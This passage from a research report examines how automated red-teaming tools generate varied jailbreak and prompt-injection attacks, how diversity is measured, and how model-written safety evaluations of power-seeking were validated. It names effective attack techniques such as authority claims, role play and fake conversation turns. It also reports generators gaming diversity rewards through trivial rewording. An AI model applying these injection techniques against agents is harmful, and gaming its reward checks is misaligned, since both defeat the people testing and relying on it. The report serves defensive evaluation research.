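RainbowPlus also replaced the comparison between two replies with a score for each reply, which is much faster. Samvelyan and colleagues had tried scoring and decided against it. When they used scores from Llama Guard, a safety classifier, their search did better when judged by Llama Guard but worse when judged by GPT-4, and it almost stopped improving once the scores reached their maximum. RainbowPlus used one Llama Guard model to guide the search and a larger one to judge the results. Its success rates may therefore partly reflect probes that suit Llama Guard models, which is another form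 of circularity.

Wang, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming*, trained several specialised generators and rewarded them for matching the requested category and style. They argue that the usual diversity measures, which compare words or meanings, can miss differences in strategy. Their method covered 27.63% more of the grid of categories and styles than earlier ways of training generators. But the earlier methods had not been trained to fill that grid, whose categories came from Llama Guard and whose styles came from an expanded version of Rainbow Teaming's list.

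*T-MAP*, which searches for attacks on software agents, warns that archive coverage is "not a definitive measure of true diversity", because an attacker could apply different styles to the same sequence of actions. The study therefore counted the distinct sequences of tool calls that carried out an attack in full. On average, about 37 of the archive's 64 cells held a fully successful attack, but the search found only about 22 distinct successful sequences.

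### Searching without a grid

A search can also group probes by similarity as they appear, without predefined categories. Shelar and Desell (2026), in *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models*, compared four versions of this approach, running each ten times. Each run began with the same 50 prompts from existing collections and evaluated 2,000 prompts in total. In every version, the 50 highest-scoring prompts became more alike as the search went on.

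The number of groups predicted neither success nor variety well. One version typically ended with 55 groups and another with two, yet both reached a median score of 0.80 for their top prompts. In the two-group version, 70 of the highest-scoring prompts belonged to no group. These came from seven topics, and 34 of them came from a single starting prompt about SQL injection, a common attack on databases. When Shelar and Desell inspected one run, they found paraphrases of the starting prompts. The 55-group version had 21 top-scoring groups on 20 topics. The contrast is partly due to the counting method, since a group counts once however many variants it contains.

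Dropping the grid does not remove the human choices either. The researchers still have to decide what counts as similar, and that decision greatly affects the grouping. Shelar and Desell sorted the same 3,139 prompts into 167 groups with one setting and 10 with another. With the second setting, most of the grouped prompts were in one group that mixed unrelated topics, because the method had linked them through chains of intermediate prompts.

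### Why rewarding success alone leads to one pattern

Repetition is worse when testers train the generator by reinforcement learning. Training changes $q(x)$, the generator's chance of writing each probe, to raise the expected success rate $S$. Since $S$ is the average of $f(x)$ weighted by $q(x)$, the generator can maximize it by writing only its most effective probe, and finding a second probe that works equally well would not raise $S$ any further.

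Developers usually add a penalty for drifting away from the original generator. If $q_0(x)$ is the original chance of writing $x$ and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty, the best solution is

$$q(x) \propto q_0(x)\, e^{f(x)/\beta}$$

Suppose the original generator was equally likely to write two probes, one of which succeeds 90% of the time and the other 50%. With $\beta = 1$, the trained generator writes the better probe about 1.5 times as often as the other, and with $\beta = 0.1$, about 55 times as often. This fits the result from Perez and colleagues, whose weakly penalised generator wrote mostly about being invisible. A strong penalty preserves variety but keeps the generator close to the original, which may be bad at finding failures.

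Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-Driven Red-Teaming for Large Language Models*, added rewards for novelty. Their method compares each new probe with all those the generator has already written during training, once for shared wording and once for similarity of meaning. The less it resembles them, the higher the reward. A repeated probe earns a smaller novelty reward than it did the first time, which pushes the generator towards different ones. A further term rewards randomness in the generator's output.

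In Hong and colleagues' first experiment, which targeted the small model GPT-2, the novelty rewards made the probes more varied without reducing the share that drew toxic replies. They also tested an earlier method that rewards variety in the target's replies. Its probes were less varied, since a generator can get different replies by repeating the same questions.

### Varied goals first, then varied styles

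In December 2024, Beutel and colleagues at OpenAI split the task into two steps. They first collected many different goals for the attacker, such as getting the target to explain a particular crime. Some goals came from a language model and others from an existing set of human-written attacks. Each goal came with a yes-or-no question about the target's reply, which another model could answer to check whether the attack had succeeded. They then trained a generator to achieve the goals, with an extra reward for staying close to an example attack for each goal. Because the examples differed, this discouraged the generator from writing the same attack every time.

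The attacks scored well on the usual diversity measures, but when Beutel and colleagues read them, they found that the generator often relied on a small set of tactics. For instance, two attacks with quite different aims could both ask for a satirical article in the same format.

They therefore had the generator make several attempts at each goal, with its earlier attempts in view, and rewarded it for changing its style. The calculation starts from an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text. It removes the part of the embedding that reflects the goal and treats the remainder, $\phi_{\text{style}}$, as style. The reward for attempt $p_T$ depends on the most similar earlier attempt:

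$$R_{\text{div}} = 1 - \max_{t<T}\, \text{sim}\big(\phi_{\text{style}}(p_t),\, \phi_{\text{style}}(p_T)\big)$$

Training multiplies this reward by the others, so a novel but useless attack receives very little reward. Generators have obtained diversity rewards through trivial wording changes, including padding, so the method also penalises length.

The table shows the results for attempts to make GPT-4 Turbo break safety rules. Higher diversity figures mean more varied attacks.

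| Training of the generator | Success rate | Diversity | Style diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, one example in the prompt | 1% | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Reward for success only | 96% | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Rewards for success and novelty | 69% | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Varied goals | 89% | 0.11 | 0.31 |
| Varied goals, repeated attempts, reward for any difference | 86% | 0.15 | 0.38 |
| Varied goals, repeated attempts, reward for a different style | 79% | 0.14 | 0.48 |

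The style reward did what Beutel and colleagues intended, although the attacks succeeded less often. It also improved most on the measure it was designed to raise, so we can't tell from the figures alone whether the generator learned more tactics. The row for novelty rewards, which tests the approach of Hong and colleagues, shows that such figures can mislead. Its attacks were four times as diverse as those from the reward for success only, but Beutel and colleagues describe them as "fairly uniform to the human eye".

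A more serious problem with the varied goals is that the success rates in the table come from a general moderation model, which flags any unsafe reply. When success required the target to do what the particular goal called for, the rate was only 15% for the generator trained on varied goals with single attempts, and 3% for those trained with repeated attempts. The generators had mostly learned to get any unsafe reply and ignore the goal. A long and varied list of goals is therefore weak evidence that a test has found varied failures.

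The goals had more influence in a second experiment, on prompt injection, where meeting the goal's criterion was the only way to succeed. The full method succeeded 35% of the time with a style diversity of 0.62, compared with 32% and 0.56 for varied goals alone. Each method had three trained generators, and their results varied widely, so the gap could easily be due to chance.

### Starting from policies or personas

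Old probes can also serve as examples of what to avoid. In *Jailbreak-Zero*, Hu, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) give a generator written safety policies, each describing a class of harm, and ask it for thousands of probes. The generator writes the first half from the policies alone. To increase variety, for each remaining probe they also show it a successful one and tell it not to repeat that topic. They argue that small changes to a successful prompt do not identify new risks, so they count a probe only if its overlap in word pairs with every earlier success is below one third, a threshold they chose by inspecting examples. This filter removes close copies, but a thorough rewording of the same idea would pass.

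In *AutoRed*, Diao, Mou and colleagues (2025) try to do without seed prompts, which they argue keep new prompts too close to the originals. Their generator receives a persona, a short description of a person such as an engineer or a pharmacist, and writes a harmful request from that person's point of view. A second model predicts how many of six small target models the request would work on, and Diao and colleagues keep the requests predicted to work on at least five.

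The resulting probes were more varied than those of five other methods. The hardest set scored 0.83 on a measure of variety based on similarity of meaning, against 0.29 to 0.67 for the other methods. But those methods mostly add a template or a string of characters to existing requests, which almost guarantees similar outputs. The comparison did not include Rainbow Teaming or any other search designed for variety.

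AutoRed starts without earlier attacks, but it then has a model rewrite low-scoring probes over several rounds, so part of its output still evolves from old probes. Its personas also act as seeds. They came from datasets that language models had written from web text, so whatever those models left out is unlikely to appear in the probes.

The successful personas were concentrated in healthcare (21%), construction (19%) and manufacturing (14%). About half were people with advanced skills, and only 2% had a negative attitude. These figures could reflect real weaknesses in the targets, since a technical question from a professional is harder to recognise as harmful. They could also reflect which personas were common in the datasets, or which ones the generator wrote about most convincingly. Running the same generator with a different set of personas would help separate these explanations. On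 the present evidence, AutoRed has replaced much of the dependence on seeds with a dependence on personas, which is harder to detect.

### Planning the variation

Bloom's diversity setting lets the tester choose how much the tests repeat. Gupta and colleagues explain that at 0.2, a set of 50 tests consists of ten scenarios and four altered versions of each. When they tried several settings, a judge model rated the tests as more varied at higher settings.

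Deliberate variations can show whether a result depends on incidental details. Gupta and colleagues scored five versions of each of ten scenarios. Scenarios that almost always or almost never brought out the behaviour had similar scores in every version. Scores for scenarios with middling averages varied much more, so a small change in the situation could determine whether the target showed the behaviour.

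The variations should not count as separate scenarios when a tester works out how precise a result is. By the same formula as for averaging several models, a correlation of $\rho$ between versions of the same scenario makes the 50 tests worth about

$$\frac{50}{1 + 4\rho}$$

independent tests. That is 50 if the versions are unrelated, about 17 if the correlation is 0.5, and ten if all five versions always give the same score. A tester who uses Bloom can make this correction because the number of scenarios is known in advance. With an evolved collection, the tester first has to work out which probes are versions of the same idea.

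## Telling a new probe from a rephrasing

Two probes can differ in their wording, their meaning, their technique or the weakness they expose. Suppose the seed is a request for the target to play a character who explains how to forge a signature. A generator could replace most of the words with synonyms, which changes only the wording. It could replace forgery with insurance fraud, which changes the meaning but keeps the role play. Or it could replace the role play with a claim that the user's employer has approved the request, which changes the technique.

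Whether these probes expose different weaknesses depends on the target. If the target relaxes its rules whenever a request takes place in an imaginary setting, role play and a word game may both succeed for the same reason, and one fix would stop both. But a target may also fail on forgery and on insurance fraud for separate reasons, even when the role play is the same.

Testers mostly want to know about weaknesses, but they tend to measure wording because that requires only the text of the probes. Measuring meaning requires an embedding model, measuring technique requires a list of techniques and someone to apply it, and measuring weaknesses requires results from the targets.

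### Wording and meaning

Self-BLEU measures only shared wording. *Persona Teaming* (Deng, Kim and colleagues, 2025) uses a version that counts single words, so word order makes no difference. By this measure, a probe rewritten with synonyms looks new, and a probe that adds "not" to ask for the opposite looks like a copy.

Embeddings handle synonyms better. The simplest check is to measure the distance between a new probe and the most similar old one, which is usually small for a paraphrase. But a probe's topic strongly affects its embedding, so two probes that use the same role play, one about forgery and one about insurance fraud, can be far apart.

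Deng and colleagues tried to separate what makes a probe work from what it is about. They had added personas, such as a political strategist and a yoga instructor, to the RainbowPlus search, and wanted to know whether the personas made the probes more varied. For each successful probe $p_i$, they subtracted the embedding of a reference text $r_i$ and kept the difference:

$$d_i = e(p_i) - e(r_i)$$

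Their score is the average distance between all pairs of these differences. The Distance-Nearest version uses the most similar unsuccessful probe as the reference, and Distance-Seed uses the seed from which the probe evolved.

Despite their names, Distance-Nearest and Distance-Seed measure how varied the differences between probes and their neighbours or seeds are, not the distances themselves. The advantage is that if a generator added the same role play to 50 seeds on different topics, Distance-Seed would be low because the 50 differences would be much alike, even though the probes would be far apart. However, both scores also rise when the changes are larger, even if they are no more varied. Distance-Nearest also depends on how many probes failed, because with more failures the nearest one is likely to be closer, which makes the differences smaller.

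The three measures gave different results for the personas. Adding a "historical revisionist" persona raised the success rate from 11% to 28%. The diversity score based on shared words fell from 0.61 to 0.51, Distance-Nearest rose from 0.92 to 0.96, and Distance-Seed stayed about the same (1.65 and 1.66). Depending on the measure, these probes could be called less varied than the originals, slightly more varied or equally varied. Deng and colleagues conclude that personas raise the success rate while mostly maintaining diversity, but all four of their fixed personas lowered the word-based score, two of them by 0.10 or more.

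### Counting techniques

Suppose a tester has sorted 1,000 successful probes by technique and found 700 that use role play, 200 that claim authority, and 50, 30 and 20 that use three other techniques. The set covers five techniques, but two of them account for 90% of the successes. A figure called the effective number takes this into account. If $p_i$ is the share of successes that use technique $i$, it is the exponential of the entropy:

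$$N_{\text{eff}} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big)$$

Here the entropy is about 0.90 and the effective number of techniques is about 2.5, so the set is about as varied as one split equally among two and a half techniques. An equal split among all five would have given an effective number of 5.

Rare techniques barely change the effective number, which would still be about 2.0 without the two rarest. But an attacker needs only one technique that works, so a tester who wants a list of ways to break the target should count the techniques covered. The tester should use the effective number to judge how much an average success rate depends on a few techniques.

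*AutoPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, November 2026) reports both kinds of measure for prompt injection. Its list of techniques, PIAtlas, comes from the same researchers' *SoK* (2026). PIAtlas sorts injections by how the text influences the model, regardless of what the injection requests. Its six classes, such as social engineering and scenario framing, contain 34 techniques and 132 sub-techniques. In the full version of AutoPI, a generator writes an attack for every sub-technique and then revises the ones that fail.

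Damianakis and Psounis compared AutoPI with three other attack tools. PIMiner uses a library of strategies it collects beforehand, Climbing the Hill trains a generator by reinforcement learning, and AutoDojo has a model improve its attacks against the target. The target was Qwen3.6-35B, working as an agent on everyday tasks from the AgentDojo benchmark. A language model labelled the techniques in each successful attack without knowing which tool had written it.

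| Attack tool | Scenarios broken | Techniques covered, of 34 | Techniques in 98 successes | Mean Jaccard distance | Effective number in 98 successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoPI, full version | 73.6% | 31 | 22.9 | 0.75 | 9.7 |
| PIMiner | 81.7% | 22 | 20.4 | 0.60 | 9.7 |
| AutoDojo | 62.2% | 21 | 18.9 | 0.45 | 3.4 |
| Climbing the Hill | 96.9% | 21 | 16.5 | 0.33 | 5.9 |

The share of scenarios broken covers the three task groups that all four tools support. For this column, the tools used about the same amount of compute, except AutoDojo, which used roughly three times as much as the others. The other columns come from longer runs.

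A tool with more successes has more chances to hit on a rare technique, so the raw counts of techniques are not a fair comparison. The fourth column therefore gives the average number of techniques in many samples of 98 successes from each tool. By this measure, AutoPI's lead over PIMiner shrinks from nine techniques to 2.5.

The Jaccard distance compares the techniques in two attacks. If their sets of techniques are $A$ and $B$, it is

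$$1 - \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

If one attack combines a claim of authority with urgency and another combines a claim of authority with an appeal to duty, they share one technique out of three, so the distance between them is 0.67. A tool's mean distance is 0 if all its successful attacks use the same techniques, and 1 if no two share any. Climbing the Hill, the most successful tool, had the lowest mean, and over 99% of its successful attacks included some claim of authority.

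The last column applies the effective-number formula to embeddings instead of technique labels. Damianakis and Psounis first replaced each attack's goal, names and addresses with placeholders, so that attacks with the same construction but different goals would look alike. They also tried a fixed template that comes with the benchmark. It broke 98 scenarios, and all 98 attacks were identical once the goals were hidden, so their effective number was 1.0.

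The comparison of techniques is circular, because AutoPI writes its attacks from the PIAtlas list and is then scored on how much of that list they cover. The embeddings are therefore a useful check. AutoPI and PIMiner tie on effective number, and PIMiner is ahead with a second embedding model. On the scenarios that the fixed template could not break, AutoPI leads with both embedding models. Its attacks are probably more varied where the target is harder to fool, but its lead across the full benchmark depends on the measure.

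The number of labels per attack also affects these scores. AutoPI's attacks are short and receive about two sub-technique labels each, compared with five or six for the other tools. Sets with few labels overlap less, which raises AutoPI's Jaccard distance. Having few labels per attack lowers its coverage in small samples, however, because a few attacks with many labels can cover much of the list. With only eight successes per tool, PIMiner covered 14.3 techniques and AutoPI 10.1, but with 98 successes per tool, AutoPI covered more. Equal sample sizes therefore don't ensure a fair comparison if the samples are very small.

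The labels also show how well a generator follows instructions. Of the 132 successful attacks from AutoPI's first pass through the list, 78% contained the technique the generator was told to use. Rainbow Teaming uses a different generator and different attack styles, but the same kind of error could leave a fair number of its cells with the wrong style.

Any count of techniques depends on the list used to classify them. *SoK* compares PIAtlas with an earlier list of 35 techniques that red-teamers use. PIAtlas splits the earlier list's "scenarios" between two classes and combines its "formal language" and "synonymous language" under rewording. The same attacks would therefore produce different coverage figures under the two lists, and neither figure would include a technique missing from both.

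A technique also counts as covered after a single success, however little the tester has explored it. *AutoPI* cites a Google DeepMind result in which Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood a general adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios. When the attacker used only one technique, inserting fake turns into the conversation, the figure fell to 36%. Trying many variants of one technique exposed failures that the broader search missed.

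### Whether old results predict the new ones

A probe's text and technique cannot show whether it exposes a new weakness, so some measures use the targets' results instead. If the results of several targets on the old probes predict their results on the new ones, the new probes reveal little about how the targets differ. *AutoBencher* (Li, Kaiyom and colleagues, 2024) turned this idea into a score for ordinary test questions.

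Let $v$ be the list of accuracies that a group of models achieves on a new dataset. Li and colleagues fit a linear regression that predicts $v$ as closely as possible from the same models' accuracies on existing datasets. If $\hat{v}$ is the prediction, then

$$\text{novelty} = 1 - \text{rankcorr}(\hat{v}, v)$$

A dataset that ranks the models exactly as predicted has a novelty of 0. Li and colleagues give the example of MMLU, a well-known test of academic knowledge. Its ranking of models has a 94% correlation with the ranking from ARC, an older science test. By this standard MMLU added little, even though its questions were new.

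AutoBencher has a language model propose topics and write questions on them, then selects topics partly by novelty score. Its history questions scored 0.39 for novelty, compared with 0.05 for human-written ones, and its mathematics questions scored 0.84, compared with 0.24. Gemini Pro ranked 6th on average in economics but 16th on questions about Fordism, the system of mass production, while the much weaker OpenChat-3.5 rose from 8th to 2nd.

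Li and colleagues used the score only for knowledge and skills, and measured harmfulness and success rate for their safety questions. A tester could apply the score to probes by replacing accuracy with the success rate against each target, but would have to allow for several problems.

Random error can look like novelty. If a new set is small or the targets are nearly equal, chance alone can change the order of the targets. Faulty questions have a similar effect. *BenchBench* (2026) compared rankings on model-written tests with established ones, and found that some kinds of test gave stable rankings while others were more sensitive to ambiguous questions. The regression also needs many more targets than old datasets. With ten targets and nine old datasets, it can usually fit any result exactly, so every new set would score zero.

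The score also cannot detect a weakness that all targets share, because the ranking stays the same. In their own safety tests, Li and colleagues found that none of the models refused harmful requests disguised as discussions of a philosophical idea. A tester would want to know about this weakness, but a score based on rankings would give no credit for finding it.

### Whether fixing one set of attacks stops others

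Another way to compare two sets of attacks is to retrain the target on each and see which version resists unfamiliar attacks better. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) describes such an experiment, which researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH Royal Institute of Technology ran in November 2026 while developing PIPETTE, a system that finds prompt injections and trains agents to resist them.

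The researchers ran two attack tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against a small model, Qwen3-4B, on 560 practice tasks. Yin, Geng and colleagues (2026) built PISmith to test defences against prompt injection. It trains a generator with reinforcement learning, and RL-Hammer is a similar tool. PISmith broke 69% of the tasks and found 7,132 working attacks, while RL-Hammer broke 33% and found 4,282.

The team then retrained one copy of the model on each collection and tested both copies against three attack methods that neither had seen. The most effective method hijacked the copy trained on PISmith's larger collection in 19 of 40 tasks, and the copy trained on RL-Hammer's in 11 of 40. The larger collection also produced the weaker defence in three of the four setups the team ran.

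The researchers attribute the gap at least partly to repetition. Once a tool finds a trick that works, it tends to reuse it across tasks (see the section on evolving probes). Both tools have a check meant to enforce variety, but it compares wording, and RL-Hammer's developers reported that their tool passed it by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. By the PIPETTE team's measure, both collections stopped becoming much more varied early in training.

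The experiment is small. If the two results were independent, a 95% confidence interval for the difference of 20 percentage points would run from about −1 to 41. The smaller collection did better in three of the four setups, but if the direction were random in each, it would do better in at least three about 31% of the time. The team also chose the 40 tasks because simple attacks had already succeeded on them against the unprotected model. Both copies faced the same tasks, so this doesn't make the comparison unfair, but neither figure estimates how often attackers would hijack such an agent in general.

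Variety may also not be the explanation, because the collections came from different tools and RL-Hammer's attacks may have resembled the test attacks more closely. Training on sets of equal size that differ only in the number of techniques would be a better test of whether variety matters. *AutoPI* cites one such study, on jailbreaks (attempts by the user to talk a model out of its rules). With the size of the training set fixed, models resisted unseen attacks better as the set covered more skills.

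In an earlier paper from the same three universities, *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) similarly argue that generating more attack texts does not necessarily teach the model to resist more kinds of attack. According to *AutoPI*, they found that adding attacks based mostly on two templates to the training data raised the success rate of an unseen kind of attack from 25.7% to 30.7%.

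PIPETTE gives the attack generator an extra reward when a successful attack uses a technique the generator hasn't found before. Attackers who could revise their injections over about 250 attempts succeeded on at most 10% of the same 40 tasks against agents trained this way. But PIPETTE also trains the agents to check, before each action, whether it serves the user's request. This check may contribute as much to the low success rate as the variety of the attacks does.

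The evidence that the number of attacks is a poor guide to the number of weaknesses therefore goes beyond this one experiment. Samvelyan and colleagues also found support for it when they retrained Llama 2 on probes from some grids and probes from other grids became almost useless. Retraining is expensive, though, and the result also depends on how well it works. A set of probes could expose many weaknesses and still produce a poor defence if it had too few examples of each.

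### What a thousand probes are worth

Repetition affects the precision of a success rate even when the tester makes no claim about variety. Suppose a set contains 1,000 probes, made up of 50 families with 20 rewordings in each, and half of the probes succeed. If every probe were independent, the standard error would be 1.6 percentage points. But suppose that results within a family have a correlation of 0.6, because a target that fails on one version usually fails on the others. The correction already used for Bloom's variations then gives

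$$\frac{1000}{1 + 19 \times 0.6} \approx 81$$

independent probes, and a standard error of 5.6 points. The 95% confidence interval is about 39% to 61%, not 47% to 53%. A tester who ignored the families might report that a new version of a model had improved by 5 points when the data could not support this.

Adding more rewordings to each family hardly helps. With five probes in each family, the set would have 250 probes, equivalent to about 74 independent ones. However many rewordings the tester added, 50 families could never be equivalent to more than 50/0.6, or about 83, independent probes. If the tester instead wrote 100 families with ten versions in each, the same total of 1,000 probes would be equivalent to about 156 independent ones.

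A tester can estimate the correlation from how much success rates vary between families. If the 20 results in each family were unrelated, these rates would vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 11 points. A correlation of 0.6 raises this to about 39 points. In practice, many families then succeed almost every time or almost never.

The calculation depends on how the tester groups the probes. If the tester groups them by shared wording, thorough paraphrases will end up in separate families, and the result will look more precise than it is. Grouping by technique creates larger families with a lower correlation inside each, because different requests that use the same technique do not necessarily succeed together. It is worth calculating the standard error with both groupings. If the two values are very different, the larger is safer to report.

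### Rewording on purpose

Testers also write rephrasings deliberately, although this report has so far treated them as waste. One reason is to find out whether a model has memorised a published test. If it has, it should do worse when the questions are reworded without changing their meaning.

In *Dynamic Evaluation of Large Language Models by Meta Probing Agents*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4-Turbo to alter questions from four benchmarks. It paraphrased the questions and answer options, and added irrelevant context and an extra wrong option. The program also shuffled the options. A second copy of GPT-4-Turbo checked that each new question still tested the same thing. GPT-4-Turbo's own accuracy fell from 84.4% to 68.9% on MMLU and from 96.2% to 84.7% on a set of science questions. It fell from 95.2% to 88.5% on a set of mathematical problems, which were altered only by paraphrasing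 and adding context.

Zhu and colleagues take the drops as a sign of memorisation, but the changes could also have made the questions harder or introduced errors, so they checked for both. Human experts reviewed 1,800 altered questions and judged 94% equivalent to the originals and 97% of the answers still correct, so faulty questions can explain only part of a 15-point drop. To check for added difficulty, they tested GPT-4 on 30 unpublished questions and their altered versions, and it scored 60% on both.

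This second check is the right one, because a model cannot have memorised unpublished questions. But it is less conclusive than it looks, because the 30 questions tested reasoning, and GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy on the published reasoning tasks had fallen by less than 1 point. The large drops were on tests of knowledge, which were not checked against unpublished questions.

Another reason to reword is to test whether behaviour is stable. Wu and Liu (2025), in *AutoEvoEval*, applied 22 kinds of change to multiple-choice questions in four MMLU subjects and measured the effect of each on accuracy, averaged over several models. On average, a change lowered accuracy by 7.3 points. Rewriting the question while keeping its meaning lowered it by only 1.3 points, and inserting random characters lowered it by 11.1. Replacing the correct option with "none of the above" lowered it by 30.7 points, and reversing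 the logic of the question lowered it by 43.8.

Reversing a question can take very few new words, but it creates a different question, so the drop of 43.8 points doesn't measure sensitivity to wording. Part of the drop may come from the scoring, because reversing a question with one right answer out of four usually leaves three right answers, and a model that names just one of them receives 0.3 points. The small average effect of rewriting doesn't prove stability either, since some questions may have become easier for a model and others harder.

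The most important use of rewording an adversarial probe is to test a repair. A developer who trains a model to refuse a particular attack needs to know whether the model now resists the technique or only the wording it was trained on. He et al. compared defences against prompt injection under fixed attacks and under adaptive ones, which kept the goal but changed the text until an attack worked. On Qwen3-4B, the success rate of the best attack on each defence averaged 21.7% with fixed attacks and 41.8% with adaptive ones. But they measured the fixed attacks on 420 cases and the adaptive ones on 40 that they had selected as vulnerable, so the choice of cases probably explains part of the increase.

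### When a rewording counts as evidence

A rewording is useful evidence when the tester is studying the effect of wording, such as whether a refusal survives a paraphrase, whether a model has memorised a test, or whether a fix covers more than the original text. The tester then has to compare the rewording with its original, keeping the meaning and technique the same. If 12 of 20 versions of a probe succeed, the target's refusal in this case is unreliable, which a single probe could not have shown.

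Reporting the same 12 successes as 12 weaknesses, or as 12 independent trials in an overall success rate, treats copies as separate results. They belong to one family, which the tester can count once or report as succeeding 60% of the time. Some testers count a family as successful if any version works. This is a reasonable measure of the worst case, but every target must then face the same number of versions, because each extra version makes it more likely that at least one will work.

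It is often unclear whether one probe is just a rephrasing of another, but test results can help decide. If two probes succeed and fail on the same targets, and training a model to resist one also stops the other, there is little reason to count them separately, even if they share no words. If a paraphrase still works after a model has been trained to resist the original, the tester should investigate it, because either the training was too narrow or the paraphrase works for a different reason.

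When results are not available, the safer way to handle doubtful cases depends on the purpose. For a published success rate, they should go in the same family, since the worst outcome is an unnecessarily wide margin of error. In a search for unknown failures, they should stay separate until someone has read them, because a filter that discards a probe as a duplicate may discard the only example of a new weakness.

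## Checking that the probes measure what they are meant to measure

A varied set of probes with no duplicates can still measure the wrong thing. A question may be ambiguous, its answer key may be wrong, or the answer that counts as a failure may have little to do with the behaviour the tester cares about. A probe is valid if the target's reply is evidence about that behaviour.

A well-documented example is a collection of questions Anthropic released in December 2022. People had rated about 23,000 of its questions about personality, opinions and goals, and the ratings were good. Two years later, other researchers found serious faults in another part of the collection.

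### How Anthropic wrote and checked its questions

In the Gopher experiment, a classifier decided which replies were offensive. *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (Perez, Ringer et al., 2023) uses questions with fixed answers instead. Each question has a label, which is the answer that a model with the tested trait would give. The target's score is the share of its answers that match the labels. Nobody has to judge free text this way, but a wrong label makes a good answer count as a bad one.

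Of the team's 154 datasets, 133 tested for a personality trait, an opinion or a stated goal. The generator received a short description of a person, such as a Buddhist, and wrote statements that this person would agree with and others would not. It then did the same for statements the person would reject. A second model picked 500 statements of each kind from 5,000, choosing those whose labels it was most confident about. The target model had to say whether it would make each statement.

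The second model was a preference model, which predicts which replies human raters will like best. Anthropic had also used it to provide the rewards when training the generator, so the model that checked the questions was not independent of the model that wrote them.

Sixteen more datasets covered risks from advanced AI, such as a desire for power or a willingness to coordinate with other AI systems. Each question describes a situation and offers two answers. For each behaviour, the researchers wrote ten examples and showed the generator five of them at a time. The preference model scored 60,000 candidates for relevance and label correctness, and the researchers kept the best 500. They ran the procedure twice so that the answer showing the behaviour was A in half the questions and B in the other half.

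Crowdworkers (paid online workers) then checked the 133 datasets. Three of them looked at every question in 11 datasets and at 100 questions in each of the others. They judged whether the question was relevant, which answer was correct and whether the correct answer was ambiguous. A majority agreed with 95.7% of the labels according to the paper's introduction, or 95.5% according to its detailed results, and the average relevance was 4.4 out of 5. For the risk datasets, the team also had crowdworkers write questions. Raters agreed with 97% of the labels on these and 93% of the labels on the model-written ones.

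A correctly labelled question can still be useless. Perez and colleagues asked for statements that someone who shares the beliefs of the philosopher Derek Parfit would reject, and got ones such as "I support slavery". The label is correct, but almost everyone would reject that statement, so a model's answer doesn't show whether it shares Parfit's particular views.

The team also reported that the generator struggled to write sound questions on subjects it understood poorly, such as cryptography, and questions that had to meet many conditions at once. The preference model sometimes favoured prototypical statements, which reduced variety, and a crowdworker noticed that few statements expressed a moderate form of a trait. The team warned that a model that writes "I desire wealth" may only be continuing the text in a likely way. The questions measure how a model describes itself, which may differ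 from how it behaves.

One dataset passed a stronger check, a comparison with an existing hand-written test. The test, Winogender, uses 60 sentences to measure whether models associate occupations with men or women. Perez and colleagues spent 40 hours developing generation and filtering steps that produced a 3,000-sentence version. For all but the smallest of the models without further training, the new set gave a result within the old set's margin of error. Agreement between two tests of the same thing is better evidence than ratings of single questions, although it is easier to achieve when one test has only 60 items and a wide margin of error.

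### Two sets of questions that disagree

In 2024, researchers made the same kind of comparison for the risk datasets, which contain about 24,500 questions in 16 categories. People wrote roughly a third of the questions. If the human-written and model-written questions in a category measure the same trait, a target should show about as much of it on both sets. The average gap was 14 percentage points for GPT-3.5 and 23 for Claude 3 Haiku, and the differences were statistically significant in at least 14 of the 16 categories. In the most extreme case, Claude 3 Haiku's answers counted as power-seeking on 25% of the human-written questions and 88% of the model-written ones.

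The rate of wrong labels the crowdworkers found is too low to explain gaps of this size. Mislabelled questions can change a score by at most their share of the test, so if 7% of the labels are wrong, the score is off by at most 7 points.

Differences in content are a more likely explanation. The researchers found that a simple classifier using embeddings of the power-seeking questions could separate the human-written from the model-written ones with 99% accuracy. Always guessing "model-written" would have been right about two thirds of the time across the whole collection. The two sets seemed to differ in formality, readability and topic, although the researchers found it hard to tell them apart when they read a random sample.

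The human-written questions always ended with "Answer:" and the model-written ones never did, so the classifier may have relied partly on formatting to separate them. High separability therefore does not show that either set is invalid, but differences in formatting can also affect how a target model answers.

The researchers then had newer models write questions from Anthropic's original examples. The gap in answers shrank to 2 or 3 points and the classifier's accuracy fell to 70%, but only after they also told the generator to cover the topics in the human-written questions. Much of the gap therefore probably came from $q$, the generator's choice of what to ask about. Closing the gap this way doesn't make the new questions more valid, because a generator that copies the human writers' topics also copies their omissions. The researchers left the topic instruction out of their final datasets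 for this reason, so the gap of 2 or 3 points doesn't apply to those datasets.

Reading the model-written questions revealed simpler faults. Some answer options contained hints, such as a note that the option was correct or an instruction not to pick it. The researchers considered these hints rare and thought the generator was probably repeating patterns from its training data. Some records had answers but no question, others had several questions, and some identical questions appeared ten or more times.

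The questions could have these faults and still get good ratings from the crowdworkers. Someone who rates one question at a time cannot notice duplicates, and a label can be correct even if the question gives the answer away.

### An answer key the wrong way round

The researchers also found that the entire answer key was inverted in the power-seeking and wealth-seeking categories. If they calculated the 88% figure with the inverted key, Claude 3 Haiku gave the power-seeking answer to only 12% of the model-written questions. The gap would then be 13 points instead of 63, and in the opposite direction.

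It is unclear from their write-up whether they corrected the key first, so the 88% is not reliable evidence of power-seeking or of how far apart the two sets are. The general finding does not depend on this figure. If the gap in this category were 13 points, Claude 3 Haiku's average gap over the 16 categories would fall from 23 points to about 20. A similar correction for wealth-seeking could lower it somewhat further.

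The crowdworkers' published ratings could not have revealed the inverted keys, because the comparison of human-written and model-written questions leaves out both of the affected categories. It covers only 13 of the 16 behaviours, omitting the desires for power, wealth and survival. Perez and colleagues say they excluded datasets in which some human-written questions had more than two options, because a label is less likely to be right by chance when there are more options. This was a reasonable way to keep the comparison fair. The inversion may also have happened when someone prepared the files for release, in which case it would not have affected Anthropic's own results.

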